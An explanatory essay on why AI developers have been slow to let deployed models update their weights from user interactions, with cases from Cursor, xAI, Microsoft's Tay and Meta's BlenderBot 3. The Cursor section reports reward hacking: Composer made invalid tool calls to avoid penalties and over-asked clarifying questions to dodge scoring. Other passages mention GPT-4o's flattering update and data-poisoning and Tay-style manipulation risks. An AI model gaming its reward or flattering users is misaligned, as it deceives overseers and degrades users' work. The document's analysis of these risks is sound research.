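# Why frontier AI developers have been slow to let deployed models learn from their users

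## What live learning is

Live learning means updating a deployed AI model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, in response to what its users do, either continuously or within hours. Most large AI models do not learn this way, and their users' conversations don't change them until their developers train and ship a new version. If a user points out a mistake to ChatGPT or Claude, the next reply will often be better, but another user who asks the same question an hour later can get the same mistake.

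Proposed explanations for why developers have been slow to let deployed models learn from their users include the risk of sabotage by malicious users, the risk that tested behaviour will degrade, privacy law, expense, and the difficulty of making a model better rather than worse. These could all be partly right. But some ways of learning from users are already routine, so we need to specify which ones developers have held back from.

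### Weights, training and use

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a weight as the strength of a connection, and large models have billions of weights. In training, the model produces an output, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Pre-training repeats this over a huge amount of text for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model, partly through reinforcement learning, which trains the model to increase a score called a reward signal. A user's thumbs-up or a passed software test can serve as this signal. Throughout training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which they can test, release or go back to.

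During use, the model's weights do not change. The model computes each reply from its context, which is the text it has been given. A correction typed into a chat becomes part of that context and can improve the next reply, but the improvement disappears once the correction leaves the context, as *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) notes.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual life of a model in four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. At the freeze, training stops and the developer settles on one checkpoint. Evaluators, inside the company or at a government institute, then test that checkpoint. Their findings hold until the next update because people are using the same checkpoint that was tested.

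Several checks on a deployed model apply only to the set of weights that was tested. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) lists a benchmark report, a review by testers who attack the model, integration tests and, increasingly, an outside sign-off. If the weights change, all of these describe the earlier model. The paper treats this loss of certification, rather than computing time, as the main constraint on learning in deployment. This is a researcher's account, not a company's explanation of its own decisions.

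### Five arrangements

Developers can let use shape a model in at least five ways, listed here roughly by how directly use changes the model.

1. A memory feature: the product saves notes or past chats and later places them in the model's context as text.
2. Periodic retraining: the developer pools many users' data, trains a new version offline, tests it and releases it.
3. Rapid retraining: the developer runs that loop every few hours on live interactions, still with a test before each release.
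4. Individual weights: each user or customer has a separate copy of the weights, or a small add-on to them, and that person's use updates it.
5. Untested continuous learning: interactions change the weights as they come in, with no test between an update and the replies that follow.

"Live learning" means rapid retraining, individual weights and untested continuous learning. Memory features don't count because they never change the weights, and periodic retraining doesn't count because its changes arrive weeks or months after the use that prompted them. Periodic and rapid retraining differ only in degree. Individual weights don't fit neatly on the scale either, because they are defined by whose weights change, and a developer could test them or not.

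The change also has to last. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a comparison led by researchers at UC Berkeley, includes one method that adjusts the model's weights for each input and resets them before the next. This is not live learning either, because nothing carries over from one user's request to another's.

Whether developers have been slow to let models learn from users depends on the kind of learning. Memory features are already on the market, and developers ordinarily use feedback by retraining models periodically. At least one coding tool uses rapid retraining. But there is no general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use, as the law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*.

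### One correction, five outcomes

Suppose a programmer in Madrid asks a coding assistant to change her team's payment service. The assistant writes code that calls a software library function removed in March, and it writes the comments in English. She replies that the function is gone, names its replacement, and says her team writes comments in Spanish.

The first lesson in her message applies to everyone who uses the new version of the library, but the second applies only to her team. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* treats this problem as central to learning from users: one message can imply several changes that apply under different conditions, or give no reliable basis for any lasting change.

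With a memory feature, the assistant writes both lessons down. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, keeps such notes as plain text files on one machine, in a separate folder for each project. At the beginning of every session, it loads the start of an index file, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, into the context. The correction therefore takes effect from the next session on, but only for her project on her computer. Her colleagues don't get it unless she copies it into the team's shared instructions. She can undo it by deleting a line. A note is only text for the model to read, though, and Anthropic warns that the model may not follow such instructions strictly. Deletion can be more complicated in other products. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

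All the other arrangements put the lesson into the weights. The experiment in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) shows the difference. In one condition, the original model receives a fact in its prompt with a question about it. In the other, the researchers train the model on the fact and then ask the question without the fact in the prompt, so any effect must come from the weights.

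Under periodic retraining, her chat is pooled with other users' chats. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal ChatGPT accounts to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on, but by default it doesn't use data from business accounts. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) puts the provider's update cycle at weeks to months. In *What's so hard about continuous learning?*, the software engineer Goedecke guesses that OpenAI trains constantly in the background and takes new checkpoints from that process, but even then users get only the checkpoints it releases. If enough people have complained about the missing function, the next version may get it right for everybody, including people who never noticed the problem. The preference for Spanish will probably have little effect once it is averaged with everyone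 else's data. If the new version turns out worse, the developer can restore the old checkpoint, but it can't cleanly remove her correction alone.

Rapid retraining shortens the wait to hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the coding-tool company Cursor turns users' reactions into reward signals and uses them to adjust all the weights of its Composer model. Cursor then runs its test suites and, if it finds no significant regression (a change for the worse), deploys the new checkpoint. The whole cycle takes about five hours. In a system like this, her reply might count as a sign of dissatisfaction, one weak signal in a very large batch. The score also carries less information than her sentence did, because it marks the answer as bad without indicating what a good one would be. The update affects every user of that model. Reversal again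 means restoring an earlier checkpoint. Each checkpoint builds on the last, so if someone notices a fault after a week, removing it could also mean discarding some thirty later updates.

Individual weights solve the problem of the Spanish comments. The cheap way to provide them is an adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights attached to a frozen model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the common kind. A model's weights sit in large tables, or matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix, $W_0$, untouched and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that for an input $x$ the layer computes

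$$W_0x + BAx.$$

Training adjusts only $B$ and $A$. If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, with $r$ much smaller than $d$ or $k$. For example, if $W_0$ has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, it holds about 151 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ together hold about 98,000 when $r$ is 4. $B$ starts at zero, so a new adapter does not change the model's output until training begins.

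*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that trains an adapter in the background on live interactions and reloads it into the running model. If the programmer had her own adapter, the model could apply both lessons the same day, and other users would get neither the Spanish comments nor the library fix. Subtracting $BA$ to remove one lesson would restore the original model exactly, but it would also remove everything else the adapter had learned from her. Upgrading the model can have the same effect because, as Goedecke points out, an adapter trained for one model may not work on its successor.

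That leaves untested continuous learning, which *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated with simulated users. After each new user message, a second model rates the previous reply as good, bad or neither. If the message contains a usable correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the second model condenses it into a hint. The system then computes the probability the original model would have given each word of its reply if the hint had been in its prompt, and trains the model towards those probabilities without the hint. The model therefore learns from the content of the correction as well as from the rating. In the experiments with simulated users, a training step followed every 16 samples. The system serves, judges and trains in parallel, and does not check new weights for safety before users receive replies from them.

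The programmer's model could learn both lessons within a few sessions. If she shares the weights with other users, they may start to get Spanish comments too; Wang and colleagues tried both shared and separate weights. Undoing the change is hardest here. An operator who kept old checkpoints can return to one, but without tests in between, it is unclear which one was still sound or whether anything went wrong at all. No reliable method exists for removing a single bad lesson from the weights, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative likens to "brain surgery", in contrast to deleting a document from a memory.

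### Why anyone wants it

Users have clear reasons to want live learning. A frozen model trained in January has no information about a library released in March. It does not learn a team's conventions, and it can repeat a mistake on the same code after someone has corrected it a hundred times. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". Many people in the field regard it as a main obstacle to AI that can do a whole job. Live learning also appeals to developers because real users supply evidence that no simulation matches.

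It is less clear how much of this requires changing the weights. Fallah and colleagues gave a small model rules to follow while a second, adaptive model tried to talk it into breaking them. The unaltered model followed the rules 27% of the time. Giving it examples from earlier rounds in its context did not help (24%), while the best method of updating its weights reached 75%. The Berkeley-led comparison likewise found that when methods only rewrote a model's instructions, the model improved quickly on one subject but lost most of the gain when it moved on to the next. Updating weights has a similar problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old abilities.

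Wang and colleagues found almost no advantage to learning in the weights when a model adapts to one user alone, which is the case users tend to imagine. They counted the sessions a simulated user needed before the model met that user's preferences without a reminder. When each user had separate weights, learning in the weights took 15.0 sessions on average, against 15.1 for either of two memory tools, though the model had less text to read. When three users shared one set of weights, it took 10.3 sessions, against 14.5 for the better memory tool. Goedecke adds that companies have tried for years to train models on particular codebases, and that it has mostly not worked.

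The three experiments used small models, and two of them simulated the opponents or users, so they are weak evidence about the largest systems. But they suggest a plausible reason for developers' slowness. If a file of notes gives a single user most of what they want, a company has less reason to update the model's weights, whatever it thinks of the dangers.

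## What developers ship and the reasons they give

Companies' data policies are fairly good evidence of what they do with conversations, because customers and regulators can hold a company to its published terms. The policies reveal little about the companies' reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI tell users which chats may be used for training, but not why a chat doesn't change the current model's weights. We have to look for reasons in executives' remarks and in the experience of Cursor, which has updated its models within hours and written about it in some detail.

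### OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic pairs a memory feature with periodic retraining. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company trains new models on data from its consumer accounts (Free, Pro and Max) when the relevant setting is on. By default, it does not train on business customers' code or prompts. To better enforce its usage policy, Anthropic may also use conversations flagged for safety review. Claude's memory is separate from this training. Transformer describes it as a database that the model can consult much like an attached file.

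OpenAI has the same two arrangements in ChatGPT. Retraining can also use users' ratings to change the weights, as it did in OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o.

Google offers something closer to individual weights. Vertex AI, its platform for building commercial AI applications, lets customers adapt Gemini with LoRA, as Transformer notes. Each customer gets its own adapter but has to prepare the examples and start the training job, and the adapted model doesn't learn from what people later type into it.

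There is less public evidence on Meta. Transformer reports that frontier models in general have their weights frozen once they are deployed. Meta's Llama models fit that description because Meta published them as files anyone can download, and those files don't change as people use them.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, writing for a competitor, give a similar account in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. They say that most other providers train on static datasets or pay people to label data, and give users a new model only in a named release every few months.

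No company appears to have launched a general-purpose model with live learning in the second half of 2026, but Gradient Flow's *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces* counts more than 20 startups whose business depends on products that improve with use. The software released so far mostly saves memories, analyses records of past work or revises a model's instructions, often with a person approving each change. Another startup, Trajectory, wants to help companies train their products regularly on real interactions. *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup* adds that technology companies have generally struggled to make products that learn from their errors in real time.

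### Grok's weekly upgrades

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, looks at first like an exception. It released Grok 4.20 as a public beta on 17 February 2026, and Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* quotes Musk as saying that "major upgrades are still landing every week". The article credits the model with a "Rapid Learning Architecture" that updates its capabilities weekly from real-world use. Aigazine, a news site, likewise describes a weekly cycle with four phases: deploy, collect, learn and validate. If these descriptions are right, xAI was retraining a general-purpose model on its users' data every week, which would be slower than Cursor's cycle but far faster than anyone else's.

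Musk's remark does not establish this, because he mentions neither users' data nor weights. A developer can ship weekly upgrades without using any conversations, for example by releasing successive checkpoints from a training run already under way, or by changing the instructions and tools around a fixed model. The "architecture" and the four phases come from secondary websites, and no xAI document seems to support them.

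xAI's own release notes for the second beta describe something more ordinary. As Aigazine summarises them, the update made Grok better at following instructions, less likely to claim abilities it lacks, tidier in typesetting mathematics and more reliable with images. Users' complaints may well have prompted some of these fixes, but a list of fixes doesn't reveal what data went into them. By Basenor's dates, the second beta also came two weeks after the first, not one.

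xAI's version names suggest fixed checkpoints. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs Release Notes* (2026) records that xAI's developer documentation added models in late June with names like "grok-4.20-0309-reasoning", where the digits look like a date, 9 March. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* gives a single release date, 14 April, for the version Google rents out. If xAI were changing these weights every week, it would have little reason to label them this way. However, this evidence covers only the versions sold to developers, and xAI could have updated the consumer app more often.

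xAI drew its clearest link between users and training in July 2025, after Grok had praised Adolf Hitler in posts on X. In a statement reported by CBS News, the company credited X's millions of users with helping it to "quickly identify and update the model where training could be improved". On a plain reading, users point out faults and xAI's staff then retrain the model, which is periodic retraining with a fast channel for complaints. Weekly upgrades in 2026 would be as consistent with this as with live learning, so periodic retraining, perhaps unusually frequent, is the safer classification for Grok.

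### Cursor's Tab and Composer

Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI built in, first tried rapid retraining on Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Programmers accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The model runs whenever they type a character or move the cursor. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor collects a very large number of acceptances and rejections.

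Its engineers wanted Tab to make fewer bad suggestions. One way is to add a filter. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a small statistical model with 11 inputs to score each suggestion, and showed nothing if the score fell below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to hold back. Jackson and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one she rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

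$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%, so a model trained to maximize its score will show a suggestion only when the user is more than 25% likely to accept it. The real reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

The training method, called a policy gradient, makes actions more likely if they earned a high reward and less likely if they earned a low one. The calculation is strictly correct only for data that came from the current weights, so after each update Cursor's engineers had to deploy the new checkpoint to users to collect fresh data. One round took between an hour and a half and two hours. Cursor therefore had a mathematical reason to move fast, apart from any wish to get improvements to users sooner.

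The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes over the same amount of use, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) while seeing about a fifth fewer. Tab got better at judging when to make a suggestion, which is a real improvement but a modest kind of learning. These figures don't show whether it learned anything new about programming.

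Composer is a more ambitious case because it is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code across a project. Jackson and colleagues described extending the method to it in a post that *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL* dates to 26 March 2026. They train on real users because a simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but not the programmer. A second AI model can simulate the programmer, but it introduces errors of its own.

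Each five-hour cycle of scoring, updating and testing uses billions of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) from use of the current checkpoint. Software in the editor records how people respond to Composer's work, usually within an hour of an edit. The signal is noisy even when the data is this fresh, and progress is visible only in large batches.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others the old one. Agent edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%. All three are improvements, measured on people doing their own work rather than on a benchmark. But Cursor chose the measures itself and published no sample sizes or margins of error with the results. They are good evidence that the loop can run without severely damaging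 the model, but weaker evidence of how much it helps.

The loop also went wrong twice through reward hacking. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and in one case the problem arose because Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid call. A valid attempt that failed earned a negative reward, but an invalid call earned none, so Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

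The second case was harder to notice. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so a reply without an edit could not lose points for bad code. Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Programmers often want such questions, so the behaviour could seem helpful. But nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and the share of replies with edits would have kept falling steeply if Cursor's staff had not noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

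Jackson and colleagues conclude that live learning makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation scores higher, whereas real users who can't get their work done will object. This seems right for broken tool calls. It is less reassuring about harmful behaviour that users like, such as the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, because they don't complain about it. The argument is also conditional, as the paper acknowledges, on a reward that truly captures what users want, and the reward failed to do that in both of Cursor's cases.

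The test before each release is also narrower than the safety evaluations described earlier. It consists mainly of CursorBench, a set of tasks from the company's own engineering work. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, lists further tests of code quality, instruction following and the handling of ambiguous requests, among other things. These tests can show that an update has made a coding assistant worse, but they would not show whether it had made a general-purpose model more willing to help with a weapon. A company that had to check for that would need to run other tests every five hours.

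### After SpaceX bought Cursor

SpaceX, which owns xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, according to Verdict. The purchase put the company that had gone furthest with live learning in the same group as a major general-purpose developer. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build at the end of November but kept the agent software that had made it popular.

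It is unclear whether Cursor still runs the five-hour cycle. Its accounts of two later models, Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, don't mention a live cycle. The Composer 2 technical report describes reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May, describes training with 25 times as many synthetic tasks as were used for Composer 2. It also describes training on short written hints, with a method much like the one in OpenClaw-RL, but applied during an ordinary training run before release.

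Cursor has since trained models with SpaceX's AI division, apparently through periodic retraining. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on Grok 4.5 in July. According to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, the model learned from trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including real interactions between developers and agents. Users' work therefore reached the weights, but in bulk and before the release. Grok 4.7 followed in November, and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* presents it as a separate release with a larger base model and a longer training run than Grok 4.6. Its model card covers safeguard evaluations and capability benchmarks. Again, there is no mention of updates every few hours.

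Cursor may have seen no need to announce the cycle again. Its terms, as ConductAtlas captured them on 9 September, still let it train on prompts and editor actions when a user's Privacy Mode is off. But Cursor turns that mode on by default for teams, which keeps much of the most informative professional use out of training. Permission to train on this data also doesn't show how soon Cursor does so.

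The cycle may have become less important for a commercial reason. Composer 1.5 scored 44.2% on CursorBench. Composer 2, which had a new round of training on a huge amount of code followed by large-scale reinforcement learning, scored 61.3%. That gain can't be compared directly with the 2.28% rise in surviving edits from live learning in Cursor's A/B test, but it suggests that a large offline run achieves much more. When Cursor announced its partnership with SpaceX in April, it said a shortage of computing power had been holding back its training. A company with that shortage has good reason to use its next batch of chips to train a bigger model.

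In the March post, Jackson and colleagues also said they were exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations. That would have moved Cursor towards individual weights. Cursor did not discuss the idea in its announcements of Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.7.

### What developers have said about continual learning

Researchers usually discuss live learning as part of continual learning, which means learning new things one after another without losing the old ones. Anthropic's leaders have been the most optimistic about it. In August 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a prominent researcher there, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. According to Transformer, which reported both remarks, they led some people online to wonder whether Anthropic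 knew something that other researchers didn't.

With less than a month of 2026 left, no product has visibly confirmed Douglas's forecast. Anthropic could have solved the problem internally, and "satisfying" is loose enough that some people might apply it to a memory feature so good that nobody missed the weight updates.

Others who have worked at the leading companies are more cautious. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Dwarkesh Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck. Andrej Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, estimated that the solution was "three or four or five" big papers away. At Google, Ali Behrouz led the work on Nested Learning, an experimental design in which some weights update faster than others. When an investor asked how far it had advanced the field, he said it might be enough, but he doubted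 it.

These people all describe continual learning as a problem to solve, and none of them, in these remarks, mentions a working system that a company has held back because it would be dangerous. This suggests, but only weakly, that companies lack a working method rather than that they are withholding one. The speakers were answering questions about research progress, where safety might not come up, and executives who compete for investors and staff have an incentive to suggest that a breakthrough is near. A company could also have safety concerns as well as technical ones, since it doesn't have to decide whether a method is safe to release until the method works.

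OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published any official explanation of why they don't update their models continuously, and their silence is hard to interpret. They might have tried it and failed, have a version that works but isn't ready, be avoiding a legal argument, or have other priorities. Goedecke remarks that technology companies' accounts of failed experiments are hard to find. The public record is therefore skewed toward successes, since Cursor wrote about Tab and Composer because they improved, and a company whose experiment made its model worse would probably have written nothing.

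### Explanations from outside the companies

Goedecke's explanation is that updating a model is easy but improving it automatically is hard. To update a model, the developer keeps feeding new data through the post-training system it already has. Cursor's experience supports him on the ease of updating, and suggests that developers can put new weights into service quickly even for a very large model. During the training of Composer 2, which has about a trillion weights, Cursor's engineers sent updated weights to data centres in the US and Europe after every training step. Each step changes the weights only slightly, so they could compress the difference to a few gigabytes.

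Goedecke argues that this is difficult because training needs people to watch it, back out of failed directions and restart runs that get stuck. He says luck also plays a part, because a developer who trained the same model a hundred times on similar data would get a hundred models with different abilities, and could release the best. Training one model continuously on a single stream of data doesn't offer that choice. Cursor's two reward hacks support the point about supervision. The loop ran every five hours, but in both cases staff had to find the fault and rewrite the reward.

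He also thinks live learning would be unsafe. Today, an attacker who plants text for a model to read has to hope that the model has access to something valuable at that moment. If the text could alter the weights, the attacker could wait until somebody gave the model access to payments. He writes that companies' safety work would become basically impossible if each customer had a separately trained model. Upgrades would also be harder, because users would be reluctant to give up a model they had trained, and some clung to GPT-4o even though they hadn't trained it. He is a software engineer who doesn't speak for these companies. His inferences give sensible reasons for a company to hold back, but they aren't evidence that any company did so for those reasons.

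*When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the obstacle is too little data. A day's use of one model yields so little useful material that training gently on it changes almost nothing, while training hard usually causes catastrophic forgetting. It predicts that memory and longer contexts will provide most of the benefit instead. Cursor avoided this problem by pooling billions of tokens from all its users for each update, so its method doesn't give each user a personal model.

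Some commentators, such as Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, doubt that companies need live learning. Lambert argues that larger models will produce something indistinguishable from it without extra work. He would also prefer that companies not offer it to the public, because he fears a repeat of social media, where fast personal feedback served the company's interests more than the user's. Developers who agree that larger models will be enough have a reason to wait even if they don't share that fear.

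The newsletter Gradient Flow treats ongoing weight updates as a matter of trust. Before a business lets a deployed model change routinely, it needs to know, among other things, how to keep out bad data, audit what the model has learned and undo updates. Gradient Flow predicts that such updates will take hold first where there is a lot of valuable work and the feedback is clear. Programming fits that description well, and Cursor can usually see within an hour whether an edit has survived. By contrast, someone who asks a chatbot whether to sign a lease may not find out for a year whether the answer was good, and she is unlikely to come back and report it.

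## Two incidents: Tay in 2016 and GPT-4o in 2025

Two public failures could have made developers wary of letting models learn from users. In March 2016 Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist messages within hours of its launch, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Tay may not have learned hatred from the internet, though that is the usual explanation. The GPT-4o case is better documented, but the account of its causes comes from OpenAI.

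### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 as an experiment in how people talk online. The bot imitated a 19-year-old American woman. Microsoft told users on Tay's website that the more they chatted with it, the smarter it would get and the more personal the experience would be, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) reports that Tay was built from anonymised public data and writing by professional comedians. Microsoft had prepared some defences, including set replies about Eric Garner, a Black man who died in 2014 after New York police put him in a chokehold.

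The defences were inadequate. People sent Tay abuse, and it was soon posting racist, sexist and anti-Semitic messages. Microsoft deleted many of them and suspended the account within 16 hours of launch, after more than 96,000 tweets. On 30 March, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during a test. The bot tweeted about smoking cannabis, then got stuck tweeting "You are too fast, please take a rest" to its roughly 200,000 followers several times a second, and Microsoft shut it down again.

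Microsoft's explanation shifted in the first three days. On 24 March it told Business Insider that Tay was a machine learning project and that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", which implies that users had taught Tay the abuse. Another statement that day, quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016), blamed a coordinated effort "to abuse Tay's commenting skills", which sounds more like misuse of a feature. On 25 March Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) and attributed the trouble to "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. He admitted a critical oversight but did not identify the vulnerability, so his account is compatible with either earlier explanation.

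The users who provoked Tay may not have coordinated. Users of the message boards 4chan and 8chan did swap tips on provoking it, but Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, thought outsiders were mistaking a spontaneous pastime for a conspiracy, since people can post rude things at a chatbot without a plan.

Microsoft had some reason not to expect this. It had released a similar bot, XiaoIce, in China in 2014, and Lee wrote that some 40 million people were using it. An essay from Santa Clara University cites one explanation for the difference from the technology site Ars Technica, which is that XiaoIce may have been protected because Chinese censors delete forbidden messages and users restrain themselves to keep their accounts. If XiaoIce learned from its users as Tay did, its success would suggest that the danger depends heavily on who the users are. But Microsoft has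 not published enough about either system to show how similar they were.

### Whether Tay learned the abuse

An offensive sentence could have ended up on Tay's account in three ways. A user could have dictated it word for word. Tay could have picked it up before the launch, from the public data Microsoft built it on. Or Tay could have picked it up from one user after the launch and then used it on another. Only the third would make Tay a warning about live learning, and even then Tay might have learned by adding phrases to a stored collection, with no change to any weights.

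The evidence for dictation is strong. Tay had a "repeat after me" function: a user typed those words, Tay agreed to do its best, the user supplied a sentence, and Tay posted it. The user could then circulate a picture of only Tay's post, as if Tay had volunteered the remark. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes one user who tried to get an anti-Semitic comment out of Tay through ordinary conversation. Tay declined to discuss the subject, so its other defences worked at least in this exchange, but the user then got the comment by using "repeat after me".

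The security blogger Davi Ottenheimer argued in *Repeat After Me* (2016) that Tay's failure had nothing to do with learning. He looked at tens of thousands of Tay's tweets and found that the objectionable ones were "almost always dictation". He also cited Russell Thomas, a doctoral student at George Mason University, who traced the "repeat after me" function to hand-written rules that Microsoft had probably taken from an older, open-source chatbot library and failed to remove. If so, Tay's objectionable tweets came mostly from an ordinary software fault. Ottenheimer's count is hard to check, though, because he described the examples he posted as a small, non-random sample.

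The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) also found that many, but not all, of the nastiest tweets were copies. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered, without anyone dictating the words, that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Tay sent the MIT Technology Review reporter an obscene remark about Taylor Swift after the reporter had done little more than doubt its abilities.

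Such replies could just as easily have come from the text Tay processed before its launch, though people often cite them as proof that it had absorbed its users' abuse. A program that had processed a great deal of public text could link Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism without trolls, and MIT Technology Review blamed nasty tweets in the training data.

Better evidence that Tay learned from its users comes from Microsoft's own staff. Kati London, a researcher there, told BuzzFeed News before the launch that "the more you talk to her the smarter she gets". But that was publicity for a new product, and it could describe Tay remembering one person's tastes. Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was more specific in a September 2016 interview with Quartz. Asked about attacks on AI, he said AI had to withstand a "corpus attack", in which people pollute the text a system learns from so that it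 picks up the wrong thing, and he gave Tay as his example. His choice of example suggests that Tay did learn from users and didn't only repeat what they told it to.

The Verge found other tweets that don't suggest steady corruption. Over 15 hours Tay called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer", equated it with gender equality, and said it loved feminism now. If Tay had been absorbing more and more abuse, its tweets should have grown steadily worse. These swings look more like a program choosing from a mixed stock of phrases to suit the conversation, although users may have been adding to that stock.

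Investigators could probably determine from Microsoft's logs whether Tay learned from its users. They would look for unusual phrases that were absent from the original data, that a user had typed to Tay, and that Tay later used in undictated replies to someone else. Walker says Tay did draw on racist remarks in this way and reproduces a tweet as an example, but a single tweet can't show where its wording came from. Microsoft never published how Tay learned. Dictation probably produced many of the worst tweets, and Tay may also have learned from users to some unknown extent.

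The hazard that people associate with Tay is real, but Tay is a poor example of it. A better one is the bot in Anthony Garvan's Bot or Not?, a 2014 game in which players guessed whether they were chatting with a person or a program. The bot learned from its earlier conversations. According to NDTV, Garvan said after Tay's failure that his bot had also started to go wrong once the game became popular on Reddit.

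### What Microsoft and Meta did afterwards

The Tay incident could have discouraged live learning even if Tay hardly learned anything, because a misunderstood incident can still frighten a company.

Microsoft's leaders have talked about Tay often. In the Quartz interview, Nadella called it a research prototype and said it had raised the question of whether to launch on a public body of text or first try a different one and watch the results. ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* describes Tay as a wake-up call for a company with few internal rules for developing AI. It traces Microsoft's current policies to an article Nadella wrote for Slate about three months after the incident.

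Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said in 2023 that Tay was "one of the catalyzing events" for the company's work on responsible AI. He also said that the lesson had not been "we should never do this again" (Mollman, 2023, *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now*). Scott was promoting the new Bing, a search engine that used OpenAI's technology, so it suited him to present an old embarrassment as preparation. Still, if Tay had persuaded Microsoft to rule out learning from users, somebody would probably have mentioned it in seven years of interviews about the lessons of Tay, which instead covered testing, principles and accountability.

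There is stronger evidence that Tay made Microsoft slow to release chatbots at all. Nearly two years after the incident, Metz and Collins reported in *To give AI the gift of gab* that Microsoft had a much more capable conversational system but was wary of releasing it, because its flaws could bring complaints and bad press. The researchers wanted it to talk to large numbers of people, partly to collect better conversations for it to learn from. One of them, Bill Dolan, said it was a problem if they couldn't have real users try the system. Caution after Tay did hold back learning from users in this case, but as a side effect. Microsoft feared that a bot would say something offensive, which a frozen model can also do.

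Tay more directly influenced the design of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to American adults in August 2022. The project's stated purpose was to learn from the public. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) name Tay in *BlenderBot 3* when they explain that some users will be hostile, and they added several defences. A separate classifier checked each reply before the user saw it, and a list of keywords caught some of what the classifier missed. If either flagged a reply or the user's message, the bot changed the subject. Users could rate each message with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and choose a reason for disliking it, so that Meta could later train on this feedback.

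The paper's title says that BlenderBot 3 "continually" learns, with an asterisk. In the footnote, Shuster and colleagues explain that training would happen in successive large batches and that "the model is not updated online". Meta chose periodic retraining even for a project whose purpose was continual learning. The researchers don't give a reason in the footnote, so Tay may or may not have influenced the choice. They also wanted to publish each new version of the model and compare it with the previous one, which is much easier with batches.

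Some users were hostile to Meta's BlenderBot 3. Paid reviewers judged 31% of the messages people sent it to be poor, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate, or about one in eight of all the messages. Users flagged only 0.16% of the largest model's messages as rude.

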